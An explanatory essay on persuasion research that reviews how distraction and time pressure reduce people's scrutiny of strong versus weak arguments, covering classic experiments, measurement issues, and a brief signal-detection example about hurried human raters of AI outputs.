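# Distraction and Time Pressure as Limits on Scrutinizing Arguments

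## What is scrutiny of an argument, and how is it measured?

In research on persuasion, scrutiny means the effortful weighing of the arguments in a message. Psychologists also call it elaboration or systematic processing. It requires attention, working memory and time, which together make up a person's processing capacity. For more than half a century, experimenters have reduced that capacity with a second task, a competing noise or a deadline to see how people's judgments change. They usually expect distracted or hurried people to be worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and think they may rely more on surface features such as the speaker's expertise. This is hard to test because scrutiny can't be observed directly. Researchers have to infer it from what people agree with and what they say they were thinking, and the inference depends on which arguments the researchers chose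 to call strong.

### Two accounts of persuasion

By the 1970s, persuasion experiments had produced conflicting results. An expert speaker increased agreement in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that the effect of a feature like expertise depends on how much thinking the audience does. At one end of a continuum, which they call the central route, people relate the arguments to what they already know and judge the proposal on its merits. At the other end, the peripheral route, a cue changes people's attitudes without their weighing the arguments. An expert source can be a cue, and so can an attractive face, a pleasant mood or the number of reasons given.

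The same words can be an argument for one reader and a cue for another. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to prefer a brand. An older smoker may read the reasons and change his mind because of good information about tar content. A teenager who doesn't smoke may notice only that the list is long and briefly like the brand more.

The rival account, the heuristic-systematic model, comes from Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Her systematic processing is much the same as the central route. Heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route. It means applying a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right or that one tends to agree with people one likes. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*,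 describe another such rule, that a long message is probably a strong one. Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route includes these rules and also processes that involve no rule, such as pairing a product with something pleasant. The two models make nearly the same predictions about distraction and time pressure. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) have argued for replacing the two modes of processing with one.

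In Chaiken's first experiment, undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should adopt a trimester system. He gave six arguments or two, and he made himself likable or unlikable by praising or insulting undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. Those expecting to discuss his topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and his likability had no effect on them. The other students were influenced by his likability but not by the number of arguments. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) instead varied the quality of the arguments in a magazine advertisement endorsed by sports celebrities or by average citizens.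 Quality had more effect on students who felt involved with the product, and the endorser had more effect on those who did not.

### Wanting to think and being able to

Both of those experiments changed people's motivation to think without changing their ability to, which is what distraction and time pressure mainly affect. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish the two. Motivation works through a person's intentions and goals, so personal relevance affects motivation. Ability limits thinking whatever the person intends, and they list distraction, the difficulty of the message and the reader's knowledge of the topic as factors that affect it.

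They give the example of a student taking a multiple-choice exam. If he doesn't care, or doesn't know the material, he may fall back on a rule such as "the answer is seldom *a*." Either cause can produce the same answers, but each needs a different remedy. On their account, a person who is motivated but short of capacity will do whatever processing is possible and rely on cues for the rest. If capacity returns while the person still cares, the arguments can start to affect the person's judgment again. In practice, low motivation and low capacity may be hard to separate, since a short deadline can also lead people to think that nobody expects much care from them.

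Experiments that vary involvement do not by themselves show how a second task or a deadline affects scrutiny. Petty and Cacioppo's model assumes that low motivation and low ability both reduce scrutiny, but that assumption needs to be tested separately.

### Building the messages and reading the thoughts

To test for scrutiny, an experimenter needs two messages that argue for the same position but differ in quality. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, describes the standard procedure. One group rates a pool of arguments for persuasiveness. The experimenter assembles the high-rated arguments into one message and the low-rated ones into another, then gives these to a second group, who report their thoughts as they take the message in. A message counts as strong if those thoughts are mostly favorable and weak if they are mostly objections. Some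 researchers instead ask people how good the arguments seem.

The best-known materials concern a "senior comprehensive exam," a test that American students would have to pass in their major before graduating. One strong argument is that grade averages at Duke University rose by 31% after such an exam was introduced, and by 8% at comparable schools without one. A weak argument might be that the exam would bring more support from parents. Handley and Runnion (2011), in *Evidence that Unconscious Thinking Influences Persuasion Based on Argument Quality*, mention another weak argument, that the exam would impress high school students by keeping up with new trends.

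The main experiment also uses thought listing. Chaiken gave her students three minutes to write down their thoughts about what the administrator had said. Two coders then independently sorted each thought by subject (the message or the administrator) and direction (positive, negative or neutral). They coded "Reason for trimester not sound logically" as a negative thought about the message, which most researchers call a counterargument, and "He was very polite" as a positive thought about the administrator. The coders' counts correlated above .8 for most categories. Handley and Runnion reduced such lists to one number by subtracting unfavorable thoughts from favorable ones and dividing by the total number of thoughts. Someone who lists five favorable thoughts, two objections and a neutral remark scores (5 − 2)/8, or about 0.38.

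Lindenberger (2025), in a master's thesis on measures of elaboration, classes thought listing as an objective measure and self-rated effort as a subjective one. But thought listing is not quite objective, because it records only what people can recall and are willing to write, and three quiet minutes of writing also give them time to think of something new. If the experimenter asks for thoughts before opinions, a distracted reader may regain some of the thinking time lost to distraction. Chaiken asked for opinions first, which avoids that problem for the opinions but not for the thoughts.

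The more common measure is the argument-quality gap, which is mean agreement after the strong message minus mean agreement after the weak one. It doesn't require the list. Handley and Runnion's students heard recordings sped up to 220 words a minute and answered on nine-point scales. Across all conditions, their attitudes averaged 6.29 after the strong message and 5.67 after the weak one, a gap of 0.62, or a little under half a standard deviation. A wide gap is evidence that people weighed what they heard, since otherwise it should not have mattered which message they got. A narrow gap is harder to interpret. It can mean that people did not think about the message, that they thought about it with a fixed bias, or that the two messages were too similar.

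The matching measure for a cue is the cue effect, which is mean agreement when the cue is favorable (an expert source, say) minus mean agreement when it is unfavorable, with the arguments held the same. When capacity falls, the merits of strong arguments and the flaws of weak ones both become harder to see, so agreement should drop for strong messages and rise for weak ones, and the gap should shrink. Experiments on a proposed tuition increase tested this prediction in 1976. The prediction for cues is looser. Petty and Cacioppo postulate that cues become *relatively* more important as scrutiny falls. That could happen because the cue effect grows, or because it stays the same while the gap shrinks. Finding no growth in the cue effect therefore doesn't refute the model, though it does count against the popular reading that distracted people actively turn to the speaker's credentials.

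### Is the definition circular?

If a strong argument is defined as one that draws favorable thoughts from people who think about it, then people who think about arguments will prefer strong ones by definition. O'Keefe raised a practical objection in 2003: someone who wants to write a persuasive message learns only that it should contain arguments people like, not which arguments those are. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a Dutch study of Petty and Cacioppo's materials, quotes his harsher remark from 1990 that the finding resembles the discovery that bachelors are unmarried. He pointed out that if strong arguments had failed to win over careful readers, researchers would have blamed the materials and kept the theory.

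O'Keefe also records the answer from the model's side, which is that the strong and weak messages are only a gauge of how much processing goes on, and nobody using them claims to explain what makes an argument good. For research on distraction I think this answer mostly works—

the definition guarantees a gap only among people who are free to think. It does not guarantee that the gap narrows when a second task occupies them, and an experiment can find that it doesn't. The cost of the circularity lies elsewhere. A shrinking gap shows that distracted people responded less to whatever had made one message more appealing than the other, and that may have little to do with logic.

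*A Normative And Empirical Approach* tested how far the labels "strong" and "weak" reflect an argument's logic. Two judges sorted Petty and Cacioppo's eighteen exam arguments, nine strong and nine weak, by type of reasoning. Each type came with critical questions. For an argument that attributes a rise in grades to harder work, one question is whether another explanation is plausible. For the strong arguments, 90% of the answers were favorable and 3% unfavorable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. The labels are therefore consistent with a logical standard, although even the weak arguments got mostly favorable answers.

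The judges answered questions about how likely the exam is to bring about the promised result and how desirable that result would be. The weak arguments scored lower on both. Ordinary readers seem to notice only the difference in desirability, which was the only one participants saw in a 1988 experiment by Areni and Lutz.

The Dutch study followed this up with sixty students at the University of Nijmegen. Every version of its message promised the same benefits from a new oral exam, but the weak versions gave worse evidence for them. Each weak version added that the university with the improved grades had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, and relied on a teacher to vouch for the improvement in teachers. Strong and weak versions persuaded equally well, even among students who had read that the exam was coming to their own university the following year. With fifteen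 readers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its check on whether involvement differed was significant only on a one-tailed test. The thoughts that students listed are more informative, as only two of the 302 mentioned the planted weaknesses.

Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, found a related problem across published studies. Some "weak" arguments promised smaller benefits than the strong ones, some promised things participants had no reason to care about, and some supported the other side by pointing to outcomes participants would want to avoid.

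An experiment with such materials largely measures whether people notice that a supposed benefit is trivial or unwelcome, which is easy to do. Finding that distraction impairs this is informative, but the effect may differ in size for flaws such as a confounded comparison or a biased witness. Readers may miss those flaws even with unlimited time, in which case distraction can't make detection much worse. One remedy is to build the flaws in deliberately. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens did this in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, where they asked 235 people without training in argumentation to judge 30 claims whose supporting arguments met or violated logical criteria.

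### When there is a right answer

Many judgments can be correct or incorrect, unlike a person's level of agreement with an exam policy. A rater is a person paid to judge AI outputs, for training or evaluation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human ratings.

Suppose a rater has to decide whether answers to math problems are correct. Hurry could make the rater worse at telling correct from wrong answers, which is a loss of discrimination. It could also make the rater readier to say "correct" whatever the answer, which is a shift in response bias. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception and memory, separates the two. The hit rate is the share of correct answers the rater accepts, and the false-alarm rate (here the same as the false-positive rate) is the share of wrong answers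 the rater accepts. Discrimination is then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the rater cannot tell the answers apart. A common index of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values; below zero, the rater leans toward accepting.

Take 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and compare an unhurried rater with two hurried ones:

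| Rater | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Hurried, more lenient | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Hurried, less discerning | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Both hurried raters accepted 31 wrong answers, nearly twice as many as before. The lenient rater can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but now accepts answers more readily. The less discerning rater accepts more wrong answers and also rejects more right ones, which is what Chaiken expected of people who rely too heavily on simple rules. A study that reports only the number of wrong answers accepted cannot distinguish between the two raters.

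## What happens to strong and weak arguments when the audience is distracted?

The earliest distraction experiments gave every listener the same message, so they could show that distracted people agreed more, but not whether those people had become worse at judging arguments or just more inclined to agree. In the two best-known of these experiments, distracted listeners agreed more with a message they did not want to hear.

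Festinger and Maccoby (1964), in *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications*, played students a speech in which a professor denounced college fraternities. As Stiff and Mongeau (2016) describe in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, one group saw an ordinary film of the professor speaking, and the other heard the same speech while watching *Day of the Painter*, an amusing short film on an unrelated subject. The second group was more persuaded, as Festinger and Maccoby had predicted. They thought that people silently argue with an unwelcome speech, and that the amusing film would leave students less able to do so.

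The film also took the professor off the screen, so distraction may not be the only explanation for its effect. Stiff and Mongeau review work by Chaiken and Eagly (1983) in which an unlikable speaker was more persuasive in audio or print than on video. Students who resented the professor might have found his case more persuasive just because they couldn't see him. The film may also have put them in a good mood, which can sway opinion without any thought about fraternities.

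In Osterhouse and Brock (1970), *Distraction Increases Yielding to Propaganda by Inhibiting Counterarguing*, students watched lights flash on a panel and called out what they saw while listening to a message in favor of raising tuition. According to Little (1972), *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, heavily distracted students produced fewer counterarguments than the others and were more favorable toward the increase. If inhibited counterarguing explains this result, the task must interfere with silent arguing while still letting students take in the message. Calling out lights may be well suited to this, if people argue silently in something like inner speech.

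### Disrupted thoughts or justified effort

Osterhouse and Brock's thought-disruption explanation extends to other messages. On this account, distraction blocks whichever thoughts a message would mainly have drawn, so it makes weak messages more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, even if objections are no easier to block than favorable thoughts. Suppose an undistracted listener has six objections to a weak message and two favorable thoughts about it, and the reverse for a strong message. If distraction halves all thinking, the weak message draws three objections and one favorable thought, so the balance of favorable thoughts minus objections rises from −4 to −2. For the strong message, it falls from +4 to +2.

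The rival explanation comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict and may change a belief to relieve the discomfort. Sanders (1975), in an article on distraction and task performance, explained that dissonance arises when people freely choose to put a lot of effort into something for very little reason. Following a speech through a distraction is hard work, and a student who has done it can justify the effort afterward by deciding that the speech was worth hearing. On this account, called effort justification, distraction raises agreement because it makes listening harder.

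Nearly any task that keeps people from thinking also takes effort, so it is hard to vary one without the other. In 1965 Zimbardo tried to vary effort with delayed auditory feedback, in which speakers hear their voices a moment late and struggle to keep talking. People who dealt with unwelcome material under the longer delay changed their opinions more, and Zimbardo credited the effort. But someone struggling to speak also has little opportunity to think of objections. Linder and Worchel found more support for effort justification in 1970, but acknowledged that their procedure might also have prevented counterarguing.

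Little repeated the essentials of Zimbardo's experiment and added a count of counterarguments. Overall, a delay of 0.42 seconds neither reduced counterarguments nor increased attitude change. Under the delay, men counterargued less and changed their opinions more, as thought disruption predicts, while women counterargued more and changed their opinions less. Little had not predicted a difference between the sexes, so this result is weak evidence about men and women. The more interesting result is that fewer counterarguments went with more opinion change in both groups, even though the delay affected the groups in opposite ways. This fits the idea that counterarguing protects people from persuasion, but it could also be that people who have already decided against a proposal write down more counterarguments.

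A third possibility, which goes back to McGuire in the 1960s, is that distraction reduces persuasion by hurting comprehension, because people can't be persuaded by arguments they don't understand. Stiff and Mongeau cite two experiments from 1968, one by Haaland and Venkatesan and one by Vohs and Garrett, in which distracted people remembered and accepted less of the message.

With an unwelcome, easily criticized message, thought disruption and effort justification both lead to more agreement. In 1973 the evidence still gave no good reason to prefer either. They part ways once the message is strong:

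| If distraction mainly... | Agreement with a strong message | Agreement with a weak message |
|---|---|---|
| disrupts thoughts | falls | rises |
| creates effort to justify | rises | rises |
| hurts comprehension | falls | falls |

The thought disruption account requires distraction to lower agreement with the strong message and raise agreement with the weak one. The drop would count against effort justification, and the rise would count against a pure comprehension account.

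### An early test with two kinds of message

Regan and Cheng (1973), in *Distraction and Attitude Change*, found that distraction made a simple, unconvincing message more persuasive and a complex, convincing one less persuasive. This helps explain why earlier experiments had disagreed, since researchers who used different messages could get opposite effects from the same distraction.

But Regan and Cheng's two messages differed in complexity as well as in how convincing they were. A complex message takes more attention to follow, so distracted listeners may have lost track of it before they could think anything favorable. In that case, poor comprehension alone could explain the fall in agreement. Distracted listeners may still have understood the simple message, and agreement could then have risen either because distraction blocked their objections or because they justified the effort of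 listening by agreeing more. So the experiment gives some support to thought disruption but doesn't separate it from these other explanations. A better comparison would keep the position and the difficulty the same and change only the quality of the arguments.

### Petty, Wells and Brock's first experiment

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tried to separate the two leading explanations of how distraction affects persuasion. In their first experiment, 132 students listened to a message that gave either strong or weak arguments for a tuition increase. Meanwhile, Xs flashed in front of them every 15, 5 or 3 seconds, or not at all. Both messages argued for the same unwelcome increase, so the students' dislike of paying more could not by itself explain why distraction affected the two differently.

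The argument-quality gap changed as follows:

| Distraction | Xs per minute | Argument-quality gap | Recall of the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.50 | No loss |
| Low | 4 | 1.41 | No loss |
| Medium | 12 | −0.02 | No loss |
| High | 20 | −0.34 | Lower |

When an X appeared every 15 seconds, the gap in persuasiveness between the strong and weak messages shrank by only 0.09 from the original 1.50, or 6%. When an X appeared every 5 seconds, the gap disappeared, because distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong one less so.

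At the highest level of distraction, the weak message did slightly better than the strong one. None of the three explanations predicts a preference for weak arguments, and the gap of −0.34 is small enough to attribute to chance in an experiment of this size.

The data are only weak evidence that people can handle a light second task and then fail abruptly as it gets heavier, although the gap does seem to drop sharply somewhere between 4 and 12 Xs a minute. If the gap had shrunk in a straight line from 1.50 at no Xs to −0.34 at 20, it would have been 1.13 at 4 Xs and 0.40 at 12. The actual gap was 0.28 higher than that at 4 Xs and 0.42 lower at 12, and with so few people, a gradual decline could easily have produced those differences.

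At the medium level of distraction, students recalled as many of the arguments as undistracted students did, but the quality of those arguments no longer affected their opinions. Taking in an argument and evaluating it seem to be separable, and it takes less distraction to disrupt evaluation. This also counts against the simplest version of the comprehension account, on which the gap between strong and weak arguments closes because people didn't hear what was said.

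McGuire's version of the comprehension account is more demanding, though, because it requires people to appreciate how the arguments support the conclusion. A student can repeat "grades rose by 31%" and get full marks on a recall test without grasping why it matters. This kind of understanding may well have declined at the medium level of distraction without any change in recall, and it is unclear where it ends and scrutiny begins. One recall measure is therefore not enough to dismiss the comprehension account, particularly since Buller (1986) found in a meta-analysis that distraction was more closely tied to poor comprehension than to reduced counterarguing.

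### How badly does effort justification do?

Effort justification could also explain why distraction narrows the gap in agreement between strong and weak messages. Sitting through a bad argument under difficult conditions is harder to justify than sitting through a good one, so a supporter could expect agreement to rise after both messages, but more after the weak one. The gap would then shrink even if distraction didn't disrupt thinking. We can rule out this explanation only if distraction lowers agreement with the strong message.

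It did fall, but this part of the evidence is thinner than the overall pattern. With 132 students spread over eight combinations of message and distraction, Petty, Wells and Brock had only about 16 people in each cell, and several of the comparisons between pairs of means were unreliable. With 16 people in each of two cells, the difference between their means has a standard error of about a third of a standard deviation:

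√(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35

A difference between two cells would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, and most effects in persuasion research are smaller than that. Analyses that pool several cells are more sensitive, so it makes sense to trust the overall change in the gap between strong and weak arguments more than the difference between any two levels of distraction.

In the second experiment, 54 students received a message supporting a position they already favored. Under effort justification, distraction should increase agreement with such a message, or leave it unchanged because there is little to justify. Stiff and Mongeau report that distraction reduced acceptance, but caution that evidence for such reductions has been limited. A comprehension account would also predict this result, so the experiment counts against effort justification but does not establish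 thought disruption.

In the first 1976 experiment, the position was unwelcome throughout, and the effect of distraction depended on the arguments. Stiff and Mongeau leave out this finding, the most informative from that experiment, when they describe the 1976 results as a difference between unwelcome and welcome positions. People who dislike a conclusion may still find a good case for it hard to rebut, and distraction can then make the speaker less persuasive.

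A different kind of evidence against effort justification comes from messages to which people have no ready answer. Tetlock's 1976 thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, used attacks on cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared in a society that people have rarely heard anyone dispute them and have little practice defending them. Some participants first read a refutation of objections to the truism, which gave them counterarguments to use later. Participants then faced the attack with no distraction, a distraction that took little effort, or one that took a lot.

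Distraction had no effect on comprehension, belief, attitudes or counterarguments. Tetlock took this as evidence against the dissonance explanation, because people should have needed to justify their effort whatever the topic. But if people have few objections to a message, there are few counterarguments for distraction to disrupt.

That reasoning works for the participants who had read no refutation, but less well for those who had read one. The refutation increased counterarguing, so on the thought-disruption account, distraction should have blocked some of these participants' objections and made them easier to persuade, but it apparently did not. Tetlock's two experiments had a hundred participants, about eight for each combination of conditions, so they could have missed an effect. The distractions may also have been too mild. Before drawing a firm conclusion, Tetlock wanted the same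 procedure repeated on a topic that people were used to debating.

### Did distraction actually block the thoughts?

The changes in agreement fit the thought disruption account, which also predicts how people's thoughts should change. Distraction should reduce counterarguments mainly among people who hear the weak message, and favorable thoughts mainly among people who hear the strong one. Each of these two measures should therefore show a statistical interaction between distraction and message strength.

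In Petty, Wells and Brock's first experiment, no interaction on the thought measures was significant. This is awkward for the explanation, which takes its name from those thoughts. Stiff and Mongeau say that the thought data weaken confidence in all explanations that trace persuasion to the listener's own thoughts. They add that most distraction studies count only counterarguments, if they count thoughts at all, so the prediction about favorable thoughts has been tested even less.

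Distraction may have changed people's thoughts even though the effect wasn't significant. Thought lists are a noisy measure. One student writes two long sentences and another writes eight fragments, and coders have to decide whether "tuition is already high" is an objection to the argument or a general remark. About sixteen people per cell may be enough to detect a large change in opinion but too few to detect the change in thoughts behind it. Still, the possibility of an undetected effect is weak support for the claim that distraction changed opinions by changing thoughts.

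Petty, Wells and Brock also used analysis of covariance to connect thoughts with opinions. The method adjusts people's opinions for the thoughts they listed and then asks how much of the experimental effect remains. If distraction changes opinions by changing thoughts, then among people with the same thoughts it should make little difference. Two equations set out the logic:

thoughts = a × distraction + other influences

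opinion = c′ × distraction + b × thoughts + other influences

The total effect of distraction on opinion is c′ + ab, where ab is the part that passes through thoughts and c′ is everything else. Since the prediction is about the gap between the strong and weak messages, "distraction" here stands for how much its effect differs between them.

In an invented example, distraction shrinks the gap in opinion by 1.5 and the gap in net favorable thoughts by 1, and each net favorable thought goes with 0.9 more agreement. The analysis would then attribute 0.9 of the 1.5 to thoughts and leave 0.6 unexplained. This looks like good evidence of mediation, and it does show that thoughts and opinions vary together as the thought-disruption account requires. If they had been unrelated, the account would be hard to defend.

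But b may be too large, because the experimenter randomly assigned the distraction but not the thoughts. Someone who agrees with a proposal for any reason will tend to write favorable thoughts about it, so part of the 0.9 may reflect the effect of opinions on thoughts. A student who trusts the university administration may also both like the proposal and think well of the arguments for it. We can't use the equations to distinguish these cases from one in which the thoughts came first and changed the opinion. Noise in the thought lists has the opposite effect on b, making it too small and leaving in c′ some of the effect that passed through thoughts.

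The 1976 evidence was weaker for distraction's effect on thoughts than for the relation between thoughts and opinions. Distraction can change opinions through thoughts only if it changes thoughts and those thoughts change opinions, so a strong relation between the two can't make up for uncertainty about whether distraction changed thoughts. Adjusting for thoughts may therefore reduce distraction's estimated effect on opinions without establishing why distraction had that effect. An experimenter could learn more by changing thoughts directly, for instance by giving some people objections and others none, as Tetlock did, and testing whether distraction then matters more.

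### Counterarguing that rises with distraction

Romer (1979), in *Distraction, counterarguing and the internalization of attitude change*, questioned Osterhouse and Brock's measure of counterarguing, called Brock's index in the paper, which counts the counterarguments that people report after the message has ended. Romer compared the index with a more direct measure and found that counterarguing increased with distraction. Over a wide range of distraction, Brock's index neither rose nor fell steadily.

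This is hard to reconcile with any account in which distraction works by blocking objections. A partial reconciliation is possible if distracted people object while listening but forget some of their objections before listing them. The earlier data could then be right even though the explanation was wrong, because the missing objections would reflect poor memory rather than a lack of resistance at the time. Romer similarly concluded that the index goes along with attitude change but doesn't show what caused it.

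Romer proposes instead that distraction keeps people from making a message part of their own beliefs, and that the apparent gains in persuasion come from the experimental situation. Participants asked to attend to a speech and a second task at once want to do well, or at least to look as if they were listening, so they may express some agreement with the speaker's position.

Romer presents this as a criticism of thought disruption, but it might produce the same pattern of results. Distracted people who don't absorb a strong message miss much of what would have persuaded them, and that loss could outweigh a little politeness toward the speaker. A weak message would have persuaded them very little anyway, so politeness would have the larger effect. Agreement would then fall after the strong message and rise after the weak one, as it did in 1976.

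The two accounts differ on whether distraction really makes people more sympathetic to weak arguments. If it does, the change should persist when someone else asks for their opinion later, with no experimenter to please. If Romer is right, much of the gain for weak arguments should disappear, while the loss for strong ones should remain.

This dispute casts less doubt on the finding about scrutiny than on the finding about persuasion. If politeness raised agreement equally after both messages, it would not change the difference between their means, so it could not have closed the gap at the medium level of distraction. Something else made the students respond less to the quality of the arguments, whether by blocking their objections or in some other way.

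Students are often taught a broader conclusion than this result supports. Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the 1976 data, has a caption stating that high distraction affected participants because it "switched them to the peripheral route." A closed gap between strong and weak arguments shows that people stopped responding to argument quality. They may have relied on a cue such as the speaker's standing, but they may equally have relied on their existing views about tuition or given a noncommittal answer near the middle of the scale. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to vary a cue along with the distraction and see whether the cue's effect grows as distraction increases.

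## Which step of thinking does distraction interrupt, and does extra time restore it?

The 1976 tuition experiment suggested that distraction can stop people from evaluating arguments they still remember. In *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, Albarracín and Wyer (2001) divided the process of forming an opinion from an argument into steps and tried to find which one distraction disrupts. In a later experiment, they doubled the reading time to see whether that would restore the disrupted step.

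### From separate claims to one attitude

The steps come from a theory that Fishbein and Ajzen published in 1975. A persuasive message usually promises that some action will have good results. On this theory, a reader judges how likely each result is and how desirable it would be, then combines these judgments into an attitude toward the action. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, still define the terms this way: a belief is a judgment of probability, and an attitude is an evaluation. The formula is

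A = Σ bᵢeᵢ

where bᵢ is how likely the reader thinks outcome i is, eᵢ is how desirable the reader finds it, and Σ adds up the products. Albarracín and Wyer measured b from 0 to 10 and e from −5 to +5.

Suppose a student reads that a comprehensive exam will raise graduates' starting salaries and improve teaching. She rates the salaries 6 for likelihood and +4 for desirability, and the teaching 5 and +3. She also expects the exam to mean more work, which the message doesn't mention, and rates that 9 and −3. Her total is

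A = (6 × 4) + (5 × 3) + (9 × −3) = 24 + 15 − 27 = 12

Another student reads in a weak message that parents will be pleased (5 and +1) and that undergraduates will get the same chance as graduate students to take such exams (8 and 0). She expects the same extra work, so her total is 5 + 0 − 27 = −22. The equal chance adds nothing, however likely it is, because she doesn't care about it. The theory is only that attitudes rise and fall with the total, so it can be useful even if nobody does this arithmetic in their head.

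Distraction could narrow the gap between these two students by impairing their judgments of likelihood or desirability. It could also leave both judgments intact but stop the students from combining them. A distracted student would then think higher salaries were both likely and desirable, but wouldn't like the exam any more as a result.

### Five minutes and a loud conversation

In Albarracín and Wyer's first experiment, 83 psychology students read a newsletter about a supposed campus referendum on comprehensive exams. Its versions averaged 657 words and gave either four strong or four weak arguments, adapted from Petty and Cacioppo's materials. The students had five minutes and could read it only once, so that distracted students could not make up for the noise by rereading. Everyone heard a tape of quiet coffee-shop sounds. While half of them read, the tape also played a loud conversation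 in which a male student tried to get to know a female student.

Distraction cut the argument-quality gap in attitudes from 2.61 to 0.62 on the eleven-point scale. The gap in beliefs about the promised outcomes hardly moved, at 2.08 without distraction and 2.10 with it. Because the scales differ, Albarracín and Wyer also converted the gaps to standard scores:

| Judgment | Gap, undistracted | Gap, distracted | Loss |
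|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the outcomes | 1.15 | 1.05 | 9% |
| Desirability of the outcomes | 1.75 | 1.20 | 31% |
| Attitude predicted by the formula | 1.58 | 1.30 | 18% |
| Attitude the students reported | 1.26 | 0.32 | 75% |

The last two rows are evidence that distraction interrupts the third step, since the distracted students apparently had the parts of a judgment but hadn't put them together. When the experimenters combined these students' own answers, the strong and weak messages still came out far apart, but most of the difference disappeared when the students did the combining themselves.

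However, the students gave those answers after the conversation had stopped, on a questionnaire that restated each outcome, so they may have worked out how likely and desirable the outcomes were at that point. Some of the gap would also exist among people who had never seen the newsletter, because a higher salary is more attractive than a pleased parent regardless of the arguments.

Albarracín and Wyer had a good check for beliefs, because they compared belief in an outcome between students whose newsletter mentioned it and students whose newsletter did not. Strong arguments raised belief by 1.40 points among distracted students and 1.20 among undistracted ones, while weak arguments raised it by 0.30 and 0.60. So distracted students found individual claims more convincing when the arguments were strong. They report no such comparison for desirability, where the loss was also larger, so it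 is less clear that distraction spared the second step.

The statistical support for separating the steps is also weak. The three comparisons between attitudes and the other judgments gave F ratios above 3.80, which Albarracín and Wyer count as significant, but the usual cutoff for a sample of this size is about 3.97. Distracted students' votes in a straw poll at the end also followed argument quality fairly well. Strong arguments raised the share voting yes by 38 percentage points among distracted students and by 51 among the others, and this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

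A more direct test of the combining step is whether the products of the likelihood and desirability ratings help predict attitudes beyond what the two sets of ratings predict separately. The products explained a further 6% of the variation in attitudes among undistracted students, but practically none among distracted students. A failure to combine should produce this pattern, although with about forty students in each group, neither figure is precise.

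Albarracín and Wyer also fitted path models, which check whether a proposed chain of causes can reproduce the correlations among a set of measures. For undistracted students, a model in which beliefs about the exam's consequences shaped attitudes toward it fitted better than the reverse. For distracted students, the reverse model fitted better, as if they had first come to like or dislike the exam and then adjusted their beliefs about its consequences.

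I would not put much weight on these models, and—

the printed correlations are one reason. In the appendix, the row for evaluations of the outcomes is the same to two decimals for distracted and undistracted students, which looks like a copying error. If its correlation of .69 with attitudes were right for both groups, distracted students' evaluations would have been as closely tied to their attitudes as anyone's, and that is hard to square with a failure to combine them.

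### What happened to the readers' own objections

Albarracín and Wyer's findings complicate the thought-disruption account. The gap in beliefs did not narrow under distraction. It should have narrowed if distraction mainly stopped people from refuting a message, because distracted students would then have found the weak claims more believable than undistracted students did. Albarracín and Wyer conclude that their distraction did not stop students from refuting individual claims.

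But people can also object to something the message never mentions, as the student in the example does to the extra work. To measure such thoughts, Albarracín and Wyer first asked 67 other students what came to mind after reading the newsletter. The seven most common answers were all drawbacks, such as capable students failing the exam. In the main experiment, undistracted students minded these drawbacks about a point less after strong arguments than after weak ones. Among distracted students, that difference disappeared and, if anything, reversed.

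Distraction may therefore still disrupt some thoughts. Albarracín and Wyer suggest that readers assess the outcomes in the message first and then turn to what they already know, so noise is more likely to cut off the later thoughts. However, the effect on drawbacks did not recur in their third experiment, and the drawbacks seem to have mattered little to attitudes in the first. Undistracted students' attitudes correlated .57 with the formula's total for the message's outcomes and only .25 with its total for the drawbacks. Among 21 students who had read no newsletter, the correlations were .18 for the message's outcomes and .47 for the drawbacks.

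### Mood as a substitute for the sum

Albarracín and Wyer expected that if distracted readers can't combine their judgments, they would base their attitudes on mood instead. Before reading the newsletter, each student wrote a letter to a friend about an extremely happy or an extremely infuriating experience, then drank Coke or bitter tonic water. Compared with a bad mood, a good mood raised distracted students' attitudes toward the exam by 1.79 points but lowered undistracted students' attitudes by 0.73.

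Distracted students therefore responded nearly three times as much to their mood as to the quality of the arguments, which had an effect of only 0.62. Their mood had nothing to do with exams, but people can't always tell where a feeling comes from. A student who felt irritable while reading may have mistaken the irritation for a reaction to the proposal.

Mood can also change how hard people think. Bless, Bohner, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Mood and persuasion* (1990), found that a distracting task removed the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones for students in a bad mood but had no effect on students in a good mood. The happy students were already doing little scrutiny, since in an earlier experiment such students were equally persuaded by strong and weak arguments unless told to attend to the content. Albarracín and Wyer tried to avoid this complication by making students angry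 rather than sad, because earlier work suggested that angry and happy people process messages similarly.

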